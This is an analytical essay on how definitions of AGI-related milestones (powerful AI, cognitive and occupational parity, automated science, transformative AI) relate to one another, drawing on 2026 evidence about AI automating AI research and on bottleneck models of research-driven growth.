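A rough calculation shows how much the number of robots and their durability matter. Suppose factories build 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. They will have built 5 million after nine years and 100 million after fourteen. If each robot lasts only a week, continued doubling could still put 100 million to work at once after 20 years, but factories would by then have to build more than 5 billion a year, and nobody would pay for that.

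Lee also expects people to remain useful for the last 1% of many jobs. It's cheaper to bolt a simple robot to a factory floor and pay someone to bring it parts than to build a robot that can walk and carry them. These leftover tasks are scattered around the world, so if production depends on a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there. A lot of knowledge also exists only in workers' heads, such as the exact settings that keep one machine in a Taiwanese chip factory running. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, even with all the textbooks.

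Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on this kind of knowledge because chip factories can't keep up with demand. More general AI might also learn an unfamiliar job by trial and error, though it would do the job badly at first. Lee accepts that people will try. Both would watch the number and quality of humanoid robots over the next few years, and Lee would watch especially their cost and ease of repair.

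### How far automation has gone

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes measuring the automation of AI research task by task. It lists more than sixty tasks in six groups: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running systems, analysing results and communicating them. Epoch AI rated each task from 0 to 5 by how much current AI automates it.

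| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for example by looking things up |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task while a person does most of it |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request, under supervision |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective. A score of 5 on every task would be good evidence of automated AI research, but AI could reach the milestone without scoring that high on all of them. Some tasks, such as writing a memo to colleagues, may become unnecessary if AI systems can share information in other ways. AI might also make progress by methods that look nothing like human research.

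OpenAI has used the list to classify what its coding agents do. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agent use grew in every category between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring training runs. By mid-August, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organisation. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of their output. That share is a poor measure of planning's importance, because the decision to run an experiment can fit in one sentence while the code for it may take thousands of lines. But OpenAI says that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

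The company announced in the same post that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave a stricter version of the milestone only a 43% probability, mainly because it was unclear whether OpenAI's system was "autonomous". People had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, agents could complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They still failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

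These results make it doubtful that OpenAI has an Automated Coder. Its agents write far more code than its engineers could, so losing them would hurt the company badly. But without the engineers, its researchers would have to steer the agents themselves and do the tasks the agents fail at. Only people inside the company could say which loss would be worse.

Google's figures show that AI can write most of a company's new code without significantly speeding up its research as a whole. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI's share of Google's new code had risen from 25% in October 2024 to 75%, with engineers reviewing the code. Yet Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI was automating some components with humans still involved. About 88% of code changes still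 needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

Coding is only part of a research project, so faster coding speeds up the whole project by less. One complex code migration at Google took a sixth of the time such work had taken a year earlier. If coding took up a quarter of a project and AI made all the coding six times faster, the project would take 0.75 + 0.25 ÷ 6 = 0.79 of the original time, making it about 1.26 times as fast. A gain of that size could easily disappear if new improvements were becoming harder to find.

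In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This may not contradict the October report, since AI can contribute to many improvements while the overall pace stays the same. His claim is harder to reconcile with the report's explanation that Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score came from more computing power and organisational investment. The report deserves more weight because it assessed the question systematically, although the situation may have changed in the weeks between the report and his statement.

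The evidence from Anthropic suggests a larger effect. METR estimated that progress there had roughly doubled, based on an 11-week investigation that included interviews with about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research in July.

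Even METR's central estimate suggests that AI research at Anthropic has not reached parity. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company would progress at 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Losing AI would therefore slow it by 40%, or somewhat more at first, because staff have reorganised their work around AI. Anthropic would have reached parity only if losing every human researcher and engineer slowed it by less than that. Such a small slowdown seems very unlikely while AI is still weak at choosing and designing research.

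Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested that weakness directly. They asked recent leading models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had just published and the models had never seen. In the human method, an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of its performance gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This is an early result based on a single method. Adequacy requires only that progress without people be above zero, so 15% would be enough, but the models still relied on Owen and Bye to choose a problem worth solving and a way to measure success. AI would have to do both for itself if the people left.

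## Which definitions imply which others

AI that did every step of research might still be unable to do an electrician's job, and a machine with an ordinary person's abilities might be useless in a laboratory. One milestone can also imply another without the reverse being true, so forecasters have to compare each pair in both directions.

Task-parity AGI needs two entries because its versions relate so differently to the other milestones. "Cognitive parity" here means Legg's minimal AGI, a single artificial agent that can do the cognitive things people typically can. "Occupational parity" means full automation of labor, the survey milestone at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. "Transformative AI" follows Karnofsky's first, broad definition. With powerful AI and automated science, that makes five milestones and twenty ordered pairs.

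The table marks a pair as conditional if the first milestone would imply the second given a plausible further claim. It marks a pair as failing if the first milestone leaves out something the second requires.

| If AI reaches | does it also reach | Verdict | Premise or counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI | Cognitive parity | Strict on one reading | Holds if powerful AI beats the best people at every virtual task; fails if it only has to excel in "most relevant fields" |
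| Powerful AI | Occupational parity | Fails | No robot can rewire an old house |
| Powerful AI | Automated science | Conditional | Directing technicians and existing robots counts as doing the work |
| Powerful AI | Transformative AI | Conditional | People use it widely and no other bottleneck holds back its effects |
| Cognitive parity | Powerful AI | Fails | One slow agent with ordinary abilities |
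| Cognitive parity | Occupational parity | Fails | A typical person can't perform surgery, and the agent has no hands |
| Cognitive parity | Automated science | Fails | A typical person is not a research scientist |
| Cognitive parity | Transformative AI | Conditional | It costs about as much as human workers or less, and employers use it on a large scale |
| Occupational parity | Powerful AI | Fails | A few thousand machines that work at human speed |
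| Occupational parity | Cognitive parity | Conditional | A collection of specialised machines counts as one agent |
| Occupational parity | Automated science | Strict | Scientists, technicians and research managers all have occupations |
| Occupational parity | Transformative AI | Conditional | Companies build the machines in large numbers and people use them |
| Automated science | Powerful AI | Fails | Many narrow research systems, none of which can write a novel |
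| Automated science | Cognitive parity | Fails | The same systems can't plan a birthday party |
| Automated science | Occupational parity | Fails | No machine can do a nurse's job |
| Automated science | Transformative AI | Conditional | The research produces a world-changing technology and people adopt it |
| Transformative AI | Any of the other four | Fails | Surveillance AI that can do nothing else |

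### Powerful AI without ordinary abilities

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* sets two standards for powerful AI relative to humans, and only the higher one guarantees cognitive parity. The higher standard requires the model to outdo the most capable people at everything a person can do through a computer. Almost any cognitive task can be presented as text, sound or video, so a system that meets this standard must at least match the typical person at almost any cognitive task.

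A forecaster who relies on the line about Nobel laureates loses this guarantee, because it requires excellence only in "most relevant fields", and Amodei's list leaves out much of what people do all day, such as noticing that a friend is upset or finding the right platform in an unfamiliar station. Memory could be another gap. The autonomy clause covers assignments that take up to weeks, so a brilliant system that forgot everything after two months could satisfy it, while most people remember for years how their workplace operates. One such failure would be enough to disqualify the system under Legg's definition.

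Other demanding milestones that allow exceptions have the same weakness. TED-AI matches top experts at "virtually all" cognitive tasks, and counting the objects in a picture could be one of the exceptions. A system could therefore qualify as TED-AI without matching the typical person at everything that person can do.

### Intelligence without hands or experience

Powerful AI does not imply parity with humans in physical work on either reading. It can operate existing robots, but no existing robot can do everything that an electrician, a nurse or a roofer does. It could talk a person through the job over an earpiece, but the survey definition counts only what "unaided machines" can accomplish. Amodei thinks people will probably keep a relative or even absolute advantage in the physical world for a significant time, and that the human economy may still make sense for a little while after powerful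 AI arrives.

Occupational parity, however, requires only that suitable machines could be built. In its questions about individual tasks, the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) explained "feasible" as something that one of the best-resourced labs could implement in less than a year. Amodei's model could in theory design robots for itself. If its designs were good and cheap enough to replace every manual worker within that year, the two milestones would arrive almost together. But nothing in the definition of powerful AI supports this prediction about motors, batteries and mechanical hands.

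Intelligence alone doesn't guarantee parity with humans even in desk jobs. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, compares a newly built superintelligence to an exceptionally bright university graduate. The graduate may have more raw ability than anyone in the firm but still has to apply for entry-level roles, because they lack practical experience, relationships and other people's trust. Running Apple or a law firm takes knowledge that people gain by living through mistakes, conflicts and business cycles. Copies of an AI could pool what they learn, but making more copies wouldn't give them experience of events that haven't happened yet.

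Ord's graduate might satisfy Amodei's intelligence clause, but it would not satisfy the interface clause, because most of a chief executive's work can be done remotely and the graduate would do it worse than the best executives. This is a good reason to ask which clause a forecaster means before treating "smarter than a Nobel laureate" as a prediction about jobs.

### Whether powerful AI automates science

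Whether powerful AI implies automated science depends mainly on whether the definition of automated science lets people do the physical lab work. Amodei describes the AI as a virtual biologist that does everything biologists do. It runs experiments by controlling laboratory robots or by telling people what to do, as the head of a laboratory instructs graduate students. By that standard, the AI would be doing biology even if people carried out its experiments, just as a professor who no longer does lab work is still doing biology.

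However, Karnofsky's definition, taken literally, also covers the graduate students' physical work. On this stricter reading, powerful AI would automate mathematics and much of computer science but only part of biology. If a forecaster counts science as automated even when humans do the physical work, and powerful AI covers every kind of thinking research needs, then their median date for automated science can't be later than their median date for powerful AI. It can be later if they require robots to do the physical work.

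Even AI research may need new data from the physical world. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research counts AI research as automated if AI can keep up the pace of progress with a fixed supply of data and computing power. He acknowledges that the AI might be unable to collect new physical data, but doubts that this matters much.

The implication also requires that many copies of one model can replace a varied group of people. Greenblatt considers a reading on which "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" doesn't include the range of outlooks found in a large company. On that reading, powerful AI could do any single job in a laboratory, but the laboratory as a whole would still need a lot of human help. He rejects the reading because it fits badly with the phrase "country of geniuses". He seems right about what Amodei means, but that doesn't establish that copies trained in the same way would disagree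 as usefully as a real country's scientists do.

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan object that Amodei's definition mixes capability with power. It includes proving theorems, which is a capability of the AI system, along with ordering materials and directing experiments, which depend on what people allow the system to do. They likewise argue that AI can't do a medical researcher's job, whatever its abilities, because people shouldn't and won't let it run large experiments on human beings.

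This is a good objection to forecasts of what AI will do, but a weaker one to claims about what it can do. Human researchers also need permission before they test a drug on anyone, and being refused doesn't make them incompetent. Karnofsky defines automated science by ability, so an AI could reach that milestone even if every ethics committee refused it permission. Forecasters who want to make permission a requirement would need to include it in the forecast question.

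### Why an ordinary mind is not enough

Cognitive parity implies neither powerful AI nor automated science. A typical adult can't design a particle detector or judge whether an immunology paper is sound, so an agent that only matches typical adults can't either. Making more copies of the agent doesn't help, because people who can't follow a proof can't check it by voting.

Whether cognitive parity implies automated science depends on how much of scientific ability comes from practice, which is unsettled for both people and machines. Karnofsky suggests that AI could first acquire general human abilities, such as learning from textbooks and brainstorming, and then learn science as a person does. But most people wouldn't become productive researchers even with good textbooks and ten free years. An AI with ordinary abilities might succeed if those people lack only patience or interest, since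 it could study all day without getting bored, but it would fail if they lack talent.

*A Definition of AGI* requires AI to match a well-educated adult, but not the combined knowledge of all such adults. Even AI that meets this standard may be unable to build a fusion reactor, which takes plasma physicists, materials scientists, software engineers and welders. Hendrycks and colleagues define two other milestones. "Recursive AI" does all AI research and development without human input. "Replacement AI" does almost all tasks, including physical ones, so well and cheaply that human labour becomes obsolete. They note that strategically important kinds of AI can arrive before or after AGI.

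The result changes when the standard is top experts. TED-AI would imply automated science if humans are allowed to do the physical work, which is also the condition for powerful AI, and if none of the few tasks TED-AI can't do is essential to research.

### Every occupation, but perhaps slowly

Occupational parity implies automated science because research consists of jobs. Grace and colleagues asked about "AI researcher" as one of four named occupations before asking about all occupations. For the implication to hold, automated science must count machines that someone could build if occupational parity counts them. Volunteers in drug trials could be an exception, since medicine needs them and no machine can take their place. But Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore aspects of work for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, and the word "essentially" in Karnofsky's definition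 leaves room for a similar exception.

This strict implication does not guarantee much additional research, because neither definition requires the machines to be fast or numerous. If the world's chip factories could make only enough chips to run 10,000 of them at human speed, the machines could still do every kind of scientific work, so science would be automated in Karnofsky's sense. But they would add little to the work of the world's human researchers. They would also fall far short of powerful AI, since Amodei's definition requires at least one million copies at ten times human speed, which would do a thousand times as much work.

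Requiring machines to be better than human workers does limit how slow they can be in some jobs. An interpreter who needs an hour for each sentence can't do the job, but a historian who takes twice as long over a book might still be the better historian. Machines must therefore match human speed in some occupations, but none requires ten times that speed.

Occupational parity comes close to guaranteeing transformative AI under Karnofsky's detailed definition. If machines could do every occupation more cheaply than people, they would satisfy its condition about the jobs that existed in 2016, unless many of those jobs had vanished for reasons other than automation. The broad definition, however, requires an actual transition, so it would not be met if nobody built the machines.

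High-level machine intelligence, the other milestone in the survey, concerns tasks instead of occupations. Grace and colleagues point out that if an occupation is a bundle of tasks, then doing every task implies doing every occupation. Yet in all three of their surveys, the respondents' combined forecast for occupations was more than sixty years later than the one for tasks.

It isn't clear why the answers differed. The wording may have affected them, since only people asked about occupations had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before answering. Respondents may also have pictured physical work only when they thought about occupations, or assumed that employers had to adopt the machines, although the instructions said otherwise. Different people answered the two questions, so the result doesn't show that any one respondent gave dates that broke the rule.

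Whether the implication is strict depends on how long a task can be. If running a hospital ward for a year counts as a task, the implication is strict. If tasks last an hour, it is only conditional, because a system that can do every task may still be unable to run the ward, which also requires deciding which task comes next and remembering why.

Because the every-task milestone guarantees so much, it is also likely to arrive late. In *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, Stein-Perlman warns that it will come after the developments that most deserve attention. It would therefore be a poor choice as an early warning, even though its wording is clearer than most.

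### Automated science without powerful AI

Enough specialised AI systems could together do all the work of research even if none of them could match a competent scientist, let alone a Nobel laureate. One system might read papers and propose experiments, another control the laboratory robots, a third analyse the results and a fourth look for mistakes. Karnofsky included collections of systems in his definition to allow for this.

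Amodei also allows powerful AI to consist of several interacting models, so a collection of models that automates science could count as one system and meet the intelligence clause in the sciences. But it wouldn't have to write a good novel, make a film or negotiate a contract better than the best people do. Running a single copy might also take an entire data centre. Karnofsky notes that such systems could copy themselves and run at different speeds, but the number and speed of the copies depend on the available hardware.

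The collection wouldn't have cognitive parity either, because research doesn't use every ordinary ability. This counterexample is weaker if science needs more of those abilities than it seems to. Research directors persuade funders, settle quarrels and notice when a colleague is hiding a failed result. The more of this an AI must do, the closer automated science comes to requiring general intelligence.

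### Transformative AI and the rest

Transformative AI implies none of the other milestones because it is defined by its effects, not its abilities. Karnofsky gives the example of AI that greatly reduces the labour needed to interpret surveillance data, and adds that whether this counts as transformative depends on how it plays out. If such AI permanently entrenched governments, it would be transformative, but it might still be unable to hold a conversation, design an experiment or do any job except its own.

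In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says he thinks today's AI is already capable enough to transform the economy, even if models never improve again, once people have spent a couple of decades reorganising their work around it. If he is right, historians may later call the models of 2026 transformative, although those models still lag behind people at many ordinary tasks.

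The reverse implication, from AGI to transformative AI, is more plausible. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that AGI would "likely (though not definitely)" meet the broad definition of transformative AI. He argued that AGI would probably be able to do most of the world's work at a reasonable cost, and that AI that could do this would probably bring about a transition. He added that AI with such broad abilities would probably far surpass people in some areas, so it might transform the world through science or weapons even if it never replaced most workers.

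A conclusion that depends on two probable steps may not itself be probable. If the steps are independent and each has a probability of 0.7, the chance that both hold is 0.49. Karnofsky may have had higher numbers in mind, and AGI could also be transformative by a route that skips the first step. Still, confidence in his conclusion depends partly on confidence in each step.

Karnofsky also had a more demanding kind of AGI in mind than Legg does. He used Wikipedia's definition at the time, a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can, which would include the work of scientists and engineers. His view doesn't extend to a slow and very expensive machine that only matches an average office worker. Minimal AGI would have to become cheap and plentiful, or improve, to be transformative.

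### Would one milestone quickly bring the rest?

The counterexamples so far could all be valid and still matter little for forecasting. If AI that reaches one milestone soon helps to build the others, the milestones would arrive at almost the same time, even though their definitions differ. A laureate-level system without capable robots, or automated science without powerful AI, would then exist only briefly.

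In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes how this could happen. Once AI contributes more to AI research than people do, the field would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands, and progress would be much faster. The resulting systems could probably learn new skills, including operating robots, running mines and making chips, from far less data than today's systems need. Automating the whole supply chain for AI would then mainly require using AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control.

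This process can start only from a milestone that includes AI research. Powerful AI includes it on Greenblatt's reading, and so do automated science and occupational parity. Cognitive parity doesn't, because a typical person can't do AI research, and neither does transformation through surveillance. So at most three of the five milestones would lead to all the others.

Even for those three, automated research has to speed up progress by a large factor. Greenblatt estimates that making engineers at AI companies ten times faster might make AI progress only about 70% faster, so that a year's progress would take about seven months. Automating all of AI research should have a much larger effect. But if computing power is scarce or new ideas become harder to find, even full automation might speed up progress less than expected. Kapoor and Narayanan write in *AGI is not a milestone* that researchers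 tend to crowd around popular ideas and neglect the ones that lead to breakthroughs. Adding automated researchers wouldn't help much if they did the same.

The improvements must also carry over from AI research to everything else. Narayanan points out that "recursive self-improvement", the usual name for AI that builds better AI, covers two very different achievements. An AI might generate thousands of small changes to a model's design, test them automatically and keep the ones that work, or it might replace the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide. The first achievement could make models faster and cheaper without making them better at work whose quality is hard to check.

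In July 2026, Narayanan thought language models were nowhere close to the great leaps of human scientific creativity, in which people find surprising connections between unrelated fields. That view is hard to maintain for mathematics, given AI's results there. For example, when an AI disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, a claim about distances between points, it connected two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related, as Ord notes in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. Such results are weaker evidence about fields in which no computer can check the answer, which are the fields that matter for this premise.

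Some steps may take time however capable the AI is, such as a drug trial that follows patients for five years. Ord thinks a superintelligence might need from six months to 20 years to become competent at senior jobs, depending on the job (*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*). Amodei expects powerful AI to help create still more powerful AI, but he thinks the effect will be smaller than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence will eventually limit what AI can do.

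Finally, people must adopt AI for it to transform the economy, but not for it to reach occupational parity, which concerns only what machines could do. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical obstacles would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years, because the industry is lightly regulated and keen on new technology (Planned Obsolescence). AI companies could also take over the work of suppliers that were slow to automate. This argument is reasonable for chip factories, but it doesn't extend to hospitals, courts and schools, which have different rules and less reason to hurry.

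The reply depends on at least four premises: research speeds up greatly, the gains carry over to other fields, the physical and time-consuming steps are short, and people allow widespread use. If the premises were independent and each had a probability of 0.8, the probability that all four hold would be about 0.41. They probably aren't independent, because an AI that greatly sped up research might also find ways to shorten experiments, so the probability could be considerably higher. A forecaster who doubts any one of the premises can still expect some milestones to come close together. For example, powerful AI could arrive soon after automated AI research even if robots lagged by decades.

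Narayanan treats self-improving AI, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as separate dimensions of progress and says that "None of these dimensions implies any of the others". He compares them to the islands of Hawaii, which sailors can call by one name from far away but need to name separately as they approach. Helen Toner similarly recommends describing vivid, concrete milestones instead of relying on the terms AGI and superintelligence.

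Narayanan's statement is mostly right as a claim about strict implication, although a superintelligence that far surpassed people at everything would surely match them at ordinary tasks. But people who expect one milestone to lead to the others are usually making a conditional claim, and differences between the definitions don't refute it. His examples of clinical trials and creativity are stronger objections because they challenge its premises.

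The reply also matters less to people who expect the first milestone soon. If the last milestone arrives three years after the first, someone who expects the first in 20 years would expect the last in 23, a difference too small to affect most plans. But someone who expects the first next year would expect the last in four years. A government preparing for mass unemployment would then have four times as long to get ready if the unemployment came with the last milestone rather than the first.

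## Whether powerful AI would be enough to transform the world

The argument that powerful AI would transform the world has four premises: somebody builds powerful AI, its owners put it to work on research and production, a shortage of intelligence is the main thing holding back progress in both, and the results spread through the economy. If all four are true, a transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution is supposed to follow.

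Assuming powerful AI exists, the argument's other premises are matters of degree. A shortage of intelligence might cause most of the delay in mathematics but very little of the delay in testing drugs, and results might take five years to spread or fifty. The argument could therefore be right that powerful AI would transform the world but wrong about how much or when.

Owners have an obvious financial reason to put powerful AI to work, but they may not use it for research. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett point out that most of the benefit of research goes to people other than the company that pays for it. If computing power is scarce, a company might earn more by renting out copies as accountants than by having them look for a malaria vaccine. Although governments and charities could pay for the vaccine work, as they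 already do, not all the "geniuses" would necessarily be scientists.

### What extra intelligence is worth

Amodei uses the economic concept of marginal returns to explain where powerful AI would help. When an air force is short of planes, the marginal return to pilots is low, meaning that another pilot adds little. Amodei proposes to study the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a task and how long the benefit takes to appear.

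His answer depends on five factors that can limit what intelligence achieves. He rejects as extreme both the view that powerful AI would solve every scientific and practical problem within days and the view that it would add very little because data and social obstacles already limit the speed of progress.

| Limiting factor | Example | What more intelligence could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells grow at their own pace, and each experiment may depend on the last | Replace some animal experiments with tests on cells |
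| Lack of data | Physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them | Help to build a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | The paths of three bodies orbiting one another are chaotic | Predict slightly further ahead |
| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials, and people's habits | Improve the trial system, within the law |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

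Slow experiments, missing data and human rules would limit powerful AI most in its first years. Amodei expects it to find ways around many of these limits later, so its effects should grow over time even if the AI stops improving.

Narayanan thinks hard limits are much more common. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he gives the example of predicting the weather precisely a year ahead, which chaos makes practically impossible for any intelligence. He believes a surprising number of tasks have limits like this and that people are already close to them. Neither he nor Amodei counts such tasks. The weather example is convincing, but it doesn't show that curing Alzheimer's disease is a similar problem.

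### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei's best-known prediction is that powerful AI would let biologists make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He bases this on the claim that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of progress in biology. Most of them are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as genome sequencing, better microscopes and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks such discoveries could happen at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers.

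The same few scientists often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. The delay before some of the discoveries is further evidence. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei adds that many breakthroughs began as cheap side projects that nobody expected much from.

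This evidence is suggestive, but it comes only from successes. In 1990, CRISPR was one of thousands of curiosities about bacteria, and even a clever researcher would have had to pick it out from the rest, which is easy to overlook in hindsight. Scientists who make several discoveries may also owe some of their success to money and well-equipped laboratories. Even if great discoveries came ten times as often, someone would still have to turn each one into treatments, which takes trials, factories and trained doctors.

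### The bottleneck formula

Suppose AI makes a share *s* of the work on a project *k* times faster, while the rest takes as long as before. If the project used to take one year, the unchanged part now takes 1 − *s* years and the accelerated part takes *s* ÷ *k* years. Hence

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s* ÷ *k*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole system.

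| Share of the work that AI accelerates | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When AI speeds up only half the work on a project, it makes little difference whether it works 10 or 100 times faster than people. To make the whole project 10 times faster, AI that works 100 times faster than people has to do about 91% of the work.

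A drug might take ten years to develop, with four years spent on thinking, analysis and paperwork and six spent waiting for cells, animals and patients to respond. AI that worked 100 times faster than people would cut the four years to about two weeks. The drug would still take just over six years, so development would be only about 1.7 times faster, far short of the tenfold speed-up needed for a century of progress in a decade.

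However, intelligence could also shorten the wait. Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a small benefit. Trials of very effective treatments produce results sooner. Regulators approved the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines in nine months, and he thinks a good drug could go from start to finish in about a year.

The COVID-19 vaccines are a favourable example because the disease was spreading fast, so researchers soon saw who caught it and who didn't. A drug that slows ageing might take decades to show its effect, even if it works well. Amodei recognises this and hopes for reliable early signs of ageing that researchers could measure instead. But researchers would first have to find such signs, then follow people for a long time to be sure the signs were reliable.

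### Running many projects at once

The formula gives the time for a single project, but a transformation depends on how much science produces in total. If 100 drug programmes are under way and each takes ten years, ten finish in an average year. If powerful AI let the world run 1,000 programmes at once, and each still took ten years, 100 would finish each year. If each programme also took only six years, about 167 would finish each year, almost 17 times the original output, although each drug would arrive less than twice as fast.

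However, none of the extra programmes would finish in the first six years. A delay like this reconciles two of Amodei's views that seem inconsistent. He is open to 1,000 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, although both average at least 100 years of progress per calendar year. Suppose the first results take four years and progress then runs at 200 times the normal rate. A thousand years of progress would take nine years in total, and a hundred would take four and a half. Running more projects in parallel would not produce any results in the first year.

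Parallel work helps only if projects don't depend on one another's results. Amodei thinks many of the great discoveries in biology, perhaps most, are independent in this way. A harder problem is that ten times as many drug programmes need about ten times as many laboratories, animals and patients. Even if powerful AI did the thinking for all these programmes, they would still need human volunteers.

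Choosing better drugs to test would ease this shortage. If one in ten drugs that enter trials works, and AI raised that to three in ten, the same number of trials would produce three times as many useful drugs. Better selection may therefore matter more than speed, because it gets more from whatever is scarce.

### Putting numbers on Amodei's phrase

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) takes up the phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" and builds a model to measure those returns. In the model, the pace of progress depends on the share of research tasks that machines perform, how well they perform them, and how much a weakness in one task holds back the rest.

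Wages make up about two-thirds of research spending in rich countries, and equipment, buildings and materials about a third. If machines became infinitely good at everything in that third while people still did the rest, the bottleneck formula would give a speed-up of 1.5. Jones gets 2.25 (1.5 × 1.5), because a laboratory can spend the money it saves on more human work, which also makes the remaining steps 1.5 times faster. If AI can improve only half of the machine tasks, since better software can't replace a telescope, the speed-up falls to 1.44.

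Much larger gains require AI to take over tasks that people do now. On the same assumptions, infinitely capable AI would speed up progress by a factor of at most 4 if it took over a quarter of those tasks, 9 if it took over half, and 225 if it took over nine-tenths.

Jones counts AI as transformative if it makes progress ten times faster. By that standard, powerful AI would not be transformative in a field where more than half of human research tasks can't be done on a computer. In pure mathematics and software design, almost all the work is thinking, so the limit on acceleration is very high, and AI's proofs in 2026 fit this prediction. Drug development and particle physics involve many experiments, so progress there might accelerate only modestly.

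These figures depend heavily on how severe bottlenecks are. Jones takes the central value from his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. That study compared teams of different people, not laboratories with different machines, so its results may not carry over to AI. Jones also gives an example from his own field, economics, where researchers often have to invert large tables of numbers. This would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, but economics hasn't sped up by nearly as much as a result.

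The example shows that a huge improvement in one task can achieve little, but it is weaker evidence about powerful AI, which would improve every kind of thinking at once. On the other hand, the figure of 225 is probably too optimistic, because it depends on researchers being able to move freely to whatever tasks AI can't do, and a good theorist may not be good at laboratory work.

Bottlenecks can appear again when the results of research reach the economy. If half of the economy's work became ten times more productive and the other half didn't change, the bottleneck formula implies that overall productivity would rise by a factor of only 1.8. Similarly, people who no longer die of cancer may die of heart disease or dementia a few years later, so a large increase in lifespan requires progress against many diseases. Jones calls this the "double bottleneck" and concludes that AI would have to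 speed up a large share of all research.

A tenfold acceleration is a demanding test, though, and Karnofsky's broad definition of transformative AI doesn't require one. Jones calculates that if AI raised annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, living standards would rise about 50-fold over 150 years, compared with about 15-fold at the old rate. Historians might well compare that change to the Industrial Revolution, even though nobody would have noticed a sudden break.

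### Whether research matters most

Erdil and Barnett think Amodei and other AI leaders overestimate how much research contributes to economic growth. Output per hour worked in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. They attribute roughly a fifth of this, about 0.4 percentage points, to private and public research. About half came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

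Erdil and Barnett expect AI to affect growth mainly by doing ordinary work. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so a machine that can replace any worker is worth far more outside the laboratory. Growth could also reinforce itself, because a larger economy can afford to build more AI workers, which make it larger still. They think this could eventually make the economy grow ten times faster than today, or more.

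The historical figures probably understate what research could do, because some of the growth that statisticians credit to equipment depends on earlier research. Companies buy new equipment partly because research has made it better. Without new inventions, a factory would eventually have all the useful machines it could hold.

The figures also come from a world in which researchers are scarce. If AI multiplied the contribution of research by ten and nothing else changed, that contribution would rise from 0.4 to 4 percentage points, and productivity would grow by 5.5% a year. Erdil and Barnett accept that fully automated research could by itself add at least a few percentage points to growth, but they claim that automating everything else would add more.

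They also argue that AI will automate many ordinary jobs before it can do all the work of a scientist. They list 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judge that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only six, including only one of the five most important. This is a good objection to the view that a brilliant reasoning model could replace a laboratory. It applies less to powerful AI, which can also plan studies, use software and manage people, though it would still need robots or technicians to prepare tissue samples.

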